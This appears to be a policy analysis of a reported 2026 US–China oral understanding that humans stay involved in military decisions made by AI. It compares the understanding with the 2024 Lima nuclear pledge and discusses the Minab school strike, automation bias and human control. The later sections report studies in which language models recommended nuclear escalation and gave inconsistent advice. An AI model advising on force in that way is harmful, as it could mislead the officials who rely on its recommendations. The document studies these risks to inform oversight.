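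The motive American officials state most often is to stay ahead of China in AI. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). For someone who believes this, talks are useful if they make the race less dangerous without slowing the United States.

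The Fudan analysis finds two further aims in Bessent's remarks. One is to spread American standards, since he said that the United States would put its own values into the best practices and "roll those out to the world". The other is to keep the talks on terrorists and criminals, a threat both governments can condemn, and away from their military rivalry. Fudan is a Chinese university and has reason to suspect American motives. A simpler reading is that Bessent, as Treasury Secretary, was worried about banks. His department was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that models like Mythos might find, and a criminal with such a model would endanger Chinese banks as well.

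If Fudan's analysts were right that the Americans wanted to avoid military subjects, that had changed by November, when Bessent listed a military rule among the trip's main achievements. The Americans may have become more confident, or they may have needed a way to respond to Xi's repeated requests without giving up much.

### Why a military rule could suit both

A rule about military decisions avoids nearly all of Trump's objections because it limits what commanders do, not what companies build, and needs no organization to run it. Trump commands the US armed forces, so he could carry out such a promise by giving orders, without any foreign official having a say. Only his opposition to "anything to control" SI, taken literally, would rule it out, and he was talking about rules that stifle the technology's development.

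For Xi, the rule would bring Washington closer to accepting human control over military decisions in general, which Biden had accepted in 2024 only for the use of nuclear weapons. Xi would not get his global organization or relief from chip controls, but he could keep seeking both. The rule would not affect his plans to spread AI through the Chinese economy. It would also be easier to defend at home than an agreement to let Americans examine Chinese models.

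Each leader would still have something to dislike. Xi asks for control, and Bessent's word "involved" is weaker. Chinese and American generals may not want their presidents to promise anything about weapons they are still developing. Trump has said that the main thing in AI is beating China, and an adviser could tell him that faster weapons are part of that.

Bessent's account is slightly more believable because the rule suits both positions. The two sides could easily have made a promise that requires so little of them, but an official could just as easily have read one into a friendly conversation. The promise requires little partly because there is no institution to judge compliance. An organization of the kind Xi wants, or even a working group under the SI Dialogue, could decide whether a particular drone or missile battery breaks the rule. Without one, the Pentagon and the Chinese military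 would each decide for themselves what counts as involving a human.

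## What kind of commitment it is, compared with the 2024 Biden–Xi nuclear pledge

On the public record, the Shenzhen understanding is an oral promise that only one of the two governments has described. It is almost certainly not legally binding. In the Lima pledge of November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge covered much less, but it is better documented because both governments put it in writing.

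### From treaties to conversations

A promise between governments can take several forms. The table ranks six of them, from strongest to weakest.

| Form | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states intend to be bound in law, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators voting consent | New START, on US and Russian nuclear forces |
| Executive agreement | The states intend to be bound, but the US president does not submit the text to the Senate as a treaty | US agreement with Italy on protecting classified information |
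| Signed political declaration | Leaders sign one text that they do not intend to be legally binding | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 |
| Joint statement | The governments issue one text in all their names, often unsigned | Trump–Xi–Putin declaration, 19 November 2026 |
| Matching readouts | Each government publishes its own account, and the same promise appears in both | Lima pledge, 2024 |
| Oral understanding reported by one side | One government describes a promise that the other has not published | Shenzhen understanding, 2026 |

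Only treaties and executive agreements create legal obligations. The other four are what Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) calls political commitments. In the United States, a treaty that needs no further legislation has the same rank as a federal statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, whereas a president can abandon a political commitment without breaking any law.

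The four political forms differ mainly in how easily a government can later deny or reinterpret its promise. Someone who wants to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding can point only to Bessent's interview, whereas with a joint statement they could point to a sentence that China issued.

The ranking does not predict which promises governments will keep, because states sometimes break treaties and honour informal promises. Treaties can also expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

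### How US law would classify it

Under US law, whether a promise counts as an international agreement depends more on its substance than on its title or format. eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the State Department's tests. There must be at least two parties, all of them states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and they must intend the undertaking to be legally binding. It must also be significant, and specific enough for someone to judge whether the parties have carried it out.

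The Shenzhen understanding has the right parties and is clearly significant, but it may not be specific enough. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of one that is too vague. Bessent's rule is more specific, since a government that launched an invasion with no person taking part would plainly have broken it. But "major" and "involved" are too loose to settle less extreme cases. The main obstacle is intent. Neither government has said anything to suggest that it accepted a legal duty, and Trump's phrase "minimum guardrails" suggests that he did not.

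An oral arrangement that meets these tests is still an international agreement, and the agency that made it must put it in writing. The regulation also requires a written version when the arrangement's status is in doubt, so that the State Department's lawyers can decide. If officials followed that rule strictly, a question within the government about the Shenzhen understanding's status might lead them to produce an American text of it.

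Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because it feared that presidents were making commitments abroad without its knowledge. A 2022 amendment extended the Act to non-binding promises that could significantly affect US foreign policy. The State Department must send Congress the texts every month and publish most of them at least every 120 days. Bessent called the Shenzhen understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, so the administration would struggle to argue that it was too insignificant for the Act to cover.

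Congress may still never receive a text. The Act requires officials to write down legally binding oral agreements but does not seem to require this for non-binding ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code under *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, also exempts any non-binding instrument that takes effect under the authorities of the Department of Defense or the armed forces. A rule about who may launch a military operation could well fall under that exemption.

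However, the subject alone does not rule out disclosure. The State Department has already reported a non-binding text on the responsible military use of AI that the United States agreed to with several other countries. The Shenzhen understanding might also qualify for disclosure, since a president made it and a Treasury Secretary announced it.

The senior member of either party on the Senate or House foreign affairs committee can also write to request a copy of a non-binding instrument. The top Democrat on the Senate committee did so in April 2025, after the administration announced arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people the United States had removed. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration then provided the diplomatic notes. A similar request about Shenzhen might at least reveal whether any text exists, although the administration could cite the military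 exemption.

The promise's absence from the State Department's next reports would prove little about what kind of commitment it is. In June 2026, Congress's audit office urged the department to make its reporting more timely and complete, and the publisher of the legal website Lawfare is suing over late and missing texts. The regulation also says that summaries of high-level meetings usually need not go to Congress if they become public within 30 days, so if the White House published a statement by 19 December, the department probably would not have to report the promise.

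### How the Lima pledge came about

Washington had wanted a statement from China on human control of nuclear weapons for some time before Lima. The United States, Britain and France had each promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the talks on AI that Biden and Xi had agreed to at Woodside, California, the previous November. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The meeting produced no pledge on nuclear weapons. It had so little lasting effect that a Fortune article, *The U.S. and China are quietly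 talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), could describe the September 2026 talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

Agreement looked less likely that summer. In July, Beijing suspended its nuclear arms-control talks with Washington in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any such talks. In September, China declined to endorse a Seoul conference document calling for human control over nuclear decisions.

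Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, when Biden had two months left in office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In its official English readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the Chinese foreign ministry uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the rest of the quoted wording is identical.

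The rest of the two AI passages matches less closely. The American readout says that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, which the Chinese one leaves out. The American readout also says that both leaders called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI. The ministry's English text omits this, though the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV included it when it summarised the Lima meeting in October 2026. Only the sentence on nuclear weapons matches closely, which suggests that officials negotiated it word by word.

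The sentence stating the 2024 pledge does not mention AI, but it appears in the readouts' passages on AI, and news reports such as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) made the connection explicit. The sentence also does not cover software that warns of an attack or proposes a response, as long as a person controls the final decision.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters afterwards that the two countries had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on "basically anything" in these areas. He called the pledge a basic principle to build on.

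A reporter asked Sullivan what had changed since China refused to sign the Seoul document, and he would not speak for Beijing. China may have preferred making the promise directly to the American president, as an equal, to joining a text written at someone else's conference. China also gave up very little, because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

### What became of it under Trump

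When reporters asked Sullivan whether Trump would carry out the pledge, he said the incoming administration had given no assurances about anything. Since Trump took office, neither government seems to have publicly reaffirmed the Lima pledge by name or withdrawn it. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV still mentioned the pledge in its summary two years later, but that summary was not a government statement.

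Specialists still treat the pledge as a foundation. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes proposals from unofficial talks between US and Chinese experts. One expert, Jiang of Fudan University, wants explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks the other side's nuclear command systems. He also wants both governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The Lima pledge has that weakness because its 13 shared words do not define "control". The newspaper reports that formal adoption of such ideas has been slow.

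Congress wrote a related principle into US law in the annual defence act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, about five weeks after Lima. Section 1638, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *All AI provisions 2025 NDAA*, states that the military's use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decision.

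A positive human action is something a person must do before the process can continue, such as turning a key or entering a code. A system that launched unless someone stopped it would go against the principle, so it is not enough at that point to have a person "on the loop", who can only step in to stop the process. The Lima pledge is about who decides to use a nuclear weapon, while section 1638 is about what must happen after the president has decided.

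Section 1638 is a statement of policy with no penalty. But it stays in force whatever Trump thinks of Biden's promise, because a president cannot repeal a statute. In 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would go further and bar AI from nuclear launch decisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill's provisions on military AI.

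### Lima and Shenzhen compared

| | Lima, 16 November 2024 | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear weapons | Military decisions that AI makes |
| Verb | "Maintain human control" | Humans "involved"; AI not "autonomous" |
| Scope | The decision to use them | "Any" military decision in one wording, "major" actions or operations in the others |
| Who stated it | Both governments, in their readouts | Bessent, in a television interview |
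| Written text | Yes, nearly identical in both readouts | None public |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes, within hours | None public, only Xi's general call for human control |
| Follow-up | No further AI talks until 2026, under Trump, and no apparent reaffirmation since Trump took office | No public steps by late November; the leaders expect to meet in Miami in mid-December |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear pledge. It applies to drones, missile batteries and target lists, which armed forces use every day, whereas nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. It also covers nuclear weapons, since firing one would be a major military action by any definition. So if Bessent's account is right, Trump has in effect accepted part of what Biden accepted in Lima.

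The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima pledge because it calls for human involvement rather than human control. An officer who only switched on an automatic launch system could count as "involved" without having controlled the decision to fire. The two governments should therefore not let the understanding replace the pledge. If they want a single rule for all weapons, they would need either to use "control" throughout or to keep a stricter sentence for nuclear weapons.

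The wider scope also makes the promise harder to keep. In Lima, Biden and Xi ruled out something neither side was about to do. A rule on conventional weapons could affect systems both militaries are buying now, so its details matter much more. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the rule would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

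### The declaration with Putin

Trump, Xi and Putin did put some promises in writing in Shenzhen. On 19 November they agreed a joint "Declaration toward Peace", which China and Russia released, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026). Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) lists four numbered points, on reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, limits on international courts, and nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention artificial intelligence, "super intelligence" or autonomous weapons.

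The declaration has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention arms-reduction talks, which Trump has wanted since his first term and China has consistently rejected because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

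That point could easily have included human control of nuclear weapons. Xi had already accepted it in Lima, and Bessent says that Trump accepted something broader that same day. Its omission is a mild reason to doubt that Trump and Xi had agreed on final wording about AI. Russia may have objected to including it, or nobody may have proposed it. The promised dialogue would still be a good place to raise it, and Russia could then join the Lima pledge.

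### Whether an unwritten promise is worth anything

A sceptic would say that an unwritten promise cannot restrain a government, because nobody can show that the government broke it. Even written promises of this kind can look empty. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war must never be fought. The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022. Croucher points out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at the use of nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the latest repetition "positive" but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

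The strongest evidence against the sceptic comes from the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Although they signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, the United States had taken the weapons off its ships by mid-1992, and both countries withdrew thousands of warheads. The START treaty on long-range weapons, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate.

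American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises, and without inspections, outsiders had no agreed way to check. But the initiatives show that two rivals can change what their armed forces do without a binding agreement.

They worked partly because the promises were clear. Bush and Gorbachev each named the weapons to be removed, in public and in their own words, so their officers knew what to do and the other side knew what to expect. Bush also had reasons to act regardless of what Moscow did. The Cold War was ending, so many American weapons had lost their purpose, and he wanted to encourage the Soviet Union to secure its weapons before it collapsed.

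Trump and Xi could also act without a treaty, but neither has announced the military rule himself or named a weapon it affects. They have less reason to act alone, since both militaries expect AI to become more useful.

Even a vague promise can help officials who want a firmer one. An American negotiator in the SI Dialogue could tell Chinese counterparts that the presidents have already accepted the principle and that only the wording is left to settle. A Pentagon lawyer could cite the promise to question a weapon that needs no operator. But Washington has no single office for AI arms control, according to The News International. The White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the subject, so each could leave the follow-up to the others.

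The understanding also creates an expectation, but it is stronger for the United States than for China until Beijing confirms the military rule. If an American system began a major attack with no person involved, China could quote Bessent's interview and accuse Washington of breaking its word. If a Chinese system did so, Beijing could reply that it had never published such a promise, though it would still have to explain why Xi keeps calling for human control of AI.

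## What it means for a human to be involved

Bessent used the word "involvement" and Xi used "control", while soldiers and lawyers also speak of human approval and human judgment. The person has to do something different in each case, though people often use the four words interchangeably.

### Involvement, approval, judgment and control

Suppose a navy has put a colonel in charge of destroying missile launchers hidden along an enemy coast. Software has searched satellite photographs, chosen 200 sites and assigned an armed drone to each.

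Involvement requires only that a person play some part in the operation. For example, a colonel might enter a code to launch drones, which takes a few seconds. The colonel has to know that an operation is starting, but not what the drones will hit. Even if the colonel cannot change the target list or call the drones back, this would satisfy Bessent's statement that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

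Approval is a decision about a specific target. Suppose software proposes 200 sites and a colonel must answer yes or no to each. The colonel has to know what each proposed target is and be able to refuse it. But at three seconds a site, the colonel can approve all 200 in ten minutes, and the log will record 200 human decisions.

Judgment means that the colonel forms an independent view of whether to strike. For that, the colonel has to know how old the photograph is, what stands next to the launcher and how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher. Assessing one site might take five minutes, and another might take a day if the colonel has to order a new photograph. The colonel also has to be free to disagree, because an officer whose superiors treat every refusal as a delay will soon stop refusing. But a person can judge well and still have no power over the outcome, as when a junior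 analyst correctly concludes that a site is a fish market but nobody reads the analyst's memo.

Control means that the person's judgment decides what happens. The colonel has to understand what is on the list and how the drones behave, including what they do if a launcher has moved or the radio link fails. The colonel also needs time before launch and during the flight, and the power to change the plan or call a drone back. If the enemy jams the link at five past six, the colonel loses control of every drone still in the air, however careful the earlier judgment was.

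| Notion | What the person must know | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | That an operation is starting | Seconds | None beyond taking part |
| Approval | What the proposed action is | Seconds for each action | To refuse it |
| Judgment | The evidence, its age and the system's usual errors | Minutes to days | To disagree without penalty |
| Control | The same, and how the system behaves once it starts | Before and throughout the action | To change or stop the action |

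People can control a weapon without approving each shot. A crew that limits an air-defence battery to a small patch of empty sea for one hour, watches it and has a stop button that works in time has more control than a colonel who clicks "yes" 200 times. US military policy already asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which is a more demanding standard than being "involved".

### A thousand targets in a day

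Time is the easiest of these requirements to measure. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the data company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, drone and satellite images, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack and with which weapons.

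O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers, with Maven's help, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that rate, one reviewer working without a pause would have at most 86 seconds for each target, and twenty reviewers dividing the targets among them would have about 29 minutes for each.

Both figures assume that one person reviews each target, that the whole review happens within those 24 hours, that the work is divided evenly and that the reviewers work without sleep. Twenty reviewers is a guess, since the actual number does not seem to be public, but it has some basis. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Different assumptions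 would change the result a great deal.

| Assumption, for 1,000 targets | Review per target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, all 24 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers, all 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers, each working 12 hours | 14 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers, each working 12 hours, two people to a target | 7 minutes from each |
| 2,000 staff, each working 12 hours | 24 hours of work |
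| Twenty reviewers, eight hours a day for the 30 days before the war | 4.8 hours |

Preparation matters more than shift patterns. Armies keep files on fixed targets such as bases and bridges for years, so much of the checking could have happened before the first strike. The pace also fell after the first day. The attackers hit 13,000 targets in the first month, or about 460 a day. At that rate, the same twenty people would have about an hour for each target.

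Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. The arithmetic supports his worry for targets that appear during the fighting. But for a fixed site, even fourteen minutes would be enough to look at a recent photograph, if the reviewer had one and saw a reason to look.

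### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

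The school stood next to, or within, a larger compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Satellite images showed the change of use, with separate entrances added by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's summary of American press reports on the Pentagon's investigation. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures, the missed note and the unconnected systems.

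Officers had another chance to catch the error. They are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery, according to a New York Times story in the Oman Observer (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). The software the Pentagon uses to develop targets contained alerts about this. Three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

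CCTV reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also relied on AI at this point, expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files on potential targets. This is a little hard to reconcile with CNN's account, since people who see warnings don't need to assume that a program would have warned them. The alerts may have appeared in a different program, or to different people. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also lists staff cuts as a cause. The headline overstates the case against AI, which is one of several causes in those findings.

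Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Software suppliers normally take this position, but it means that some officers were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir said it was not responsible for providing.

The role of Claude, an Anthropic model that ran alongside Maven, is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic said that Claude had not drawn up target lists (Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*), but The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Point of interest" and "suggested target" may be two names for the same thing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the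 final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

The Pentagon has published very little. By 11 March its investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States carried out the attack, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official told CNN that the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further study (KEYT). In July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026), and the findings remained unpublished as of 26 November. Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the full report could change that account.

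People were involved throughout, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nobody seems to have offered evidence to the contrary. If he is right, the strike had human approval as well as human involvement. Analysts also showed good judgment in 2019, but their note did not reach the people choosing targets in 2026. Nobody had control in the full sense, because nobody who knew what the analysts knew had the power to remove the school from the target list.

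Several writers conclude that people were at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. These writers are probably right about who was at fault, which makes the Shenzhen understanding look weaker. If the main failures were human, requiring human involvement would have changed nothing. The opening attack on Iran would have complied with all three of Bessent's wordings.

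Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Such checks need records. Airwars reports that after American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in 2024, a US military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes used the software, a commander cannot learn how often it misleads the people who approve them.

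### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person either to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The Central Command staff who assumed that Maven would flag stale data seem to have made the second kind of error.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the first large experiments on automation bias in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with part of each picture hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could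 change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a little more 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool but not enough to know where it fails. People also switched more often when the task was harder. These figures include every change of answer, even sensible ones, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error.

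In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. To measure bias, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

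Training may explain the gap. Kahn and colleagues lean towards that view but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test three years earlier, before chatbots were common, and came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and just under half of those invited took part. Still, this is the best evidence so far that officers can learn to distrust a machine when they should.

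Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably misleading as evidence that people reject correct AI advice far more often than they follow incorrect advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which a cadet received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

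The experiment also made good judgment easier than Maven does. Participants identified the aircraft themselves before receiving any advice, whereas an officer with a target list sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more errors from automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As targeting software improves, the person approving its output may find its remaining mistakes harder to catch. The experiment could not measure the other form of automation bias, in which people do nothing because no alert appears.

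### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An officer who approves a machine's proposals depends on the quality and consistency of those proposals. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but these statements don't rule out language models as advisers. Several recent studies have tested what a model might recommend in that role.

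Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

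GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Real leaders are most likely to rely on AI when time is short, so a model that seemed cautious in tests without time pressure could give very different advice in a crisis. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the other details.

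A game rewards winning, which may push models towards force. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and each model recommended use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

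The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis history and changed only the language of the prompt. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

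These studies do not show how governments' own systems behave. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether human advisers would be calmer or more consistent. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested. But a human who makes decisions with a model's advice needs to know about the instability. A president who asks a model once will see one confident recommendation, with no sign that the same question might produce the opposite answer a minute later. Without knowing this, the president could still approve or reject the advice, but could not properly judge how much weight to give it.

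### When people help and when they fail

The best-known example used to argue for keeping a person in the process is the false alarm of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five, he knew the system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

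Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so he did not control the Soviet response. He contributed judgment, which he could exercise because he knew how the system could fail, had a second source to compare it with, and had a few minutes to think. A less knowledgeable officer in his position would have been just as involved and might have passed the warning on. This is only one case, however, and Petrov later admitted that he had not been sure. If the attack had been real, his report would have delayed the Soviet response.

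Human supervision failed twice in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, and on 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet, killing its pilot. The system had misidentified both aircraft as enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide and no strong reason to doubt what the screen showed.

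People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A critic of the Shenzhen understanding could argue that a human role sometimes leads to deaths. People get tired and frightened, and a computer can compare a radar track with airline timetables faster than a sailor can.

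That argument is strong for tasks where the machine is more accurate. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather (Air Force Times). Image recognition has improved quickly since then, so the software may now be more accurate than the analysts. But recognising an object is only part of the decision. A program could correctly identify a building in Minab and still have no record that children had started going to school there, if that information was in a database it could not read.

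Air defence requires fast decisions, but there is little need for speed in a planned strike on a building. No incoming missile forced the officers at Central Command to hurry when they left the Minab site on their list, and satellite images had shown the football pitch for eight years.

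## Which weapons and actions the words would cover

Bessent's three wordings, as AsiaOne gives them, can serve as rules, and a weapon that satisfies one of them can break another:

- Rule A: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- Rule B: SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Rule C: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

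### How the three rules fit together

Rule A has the widest scope but requires only that a person be involved. Rule B covers only major actions but is stricter, because a system that acts autonomously violates it even if a person played some part earlier. Rule C covers only the moment a major operation begins.

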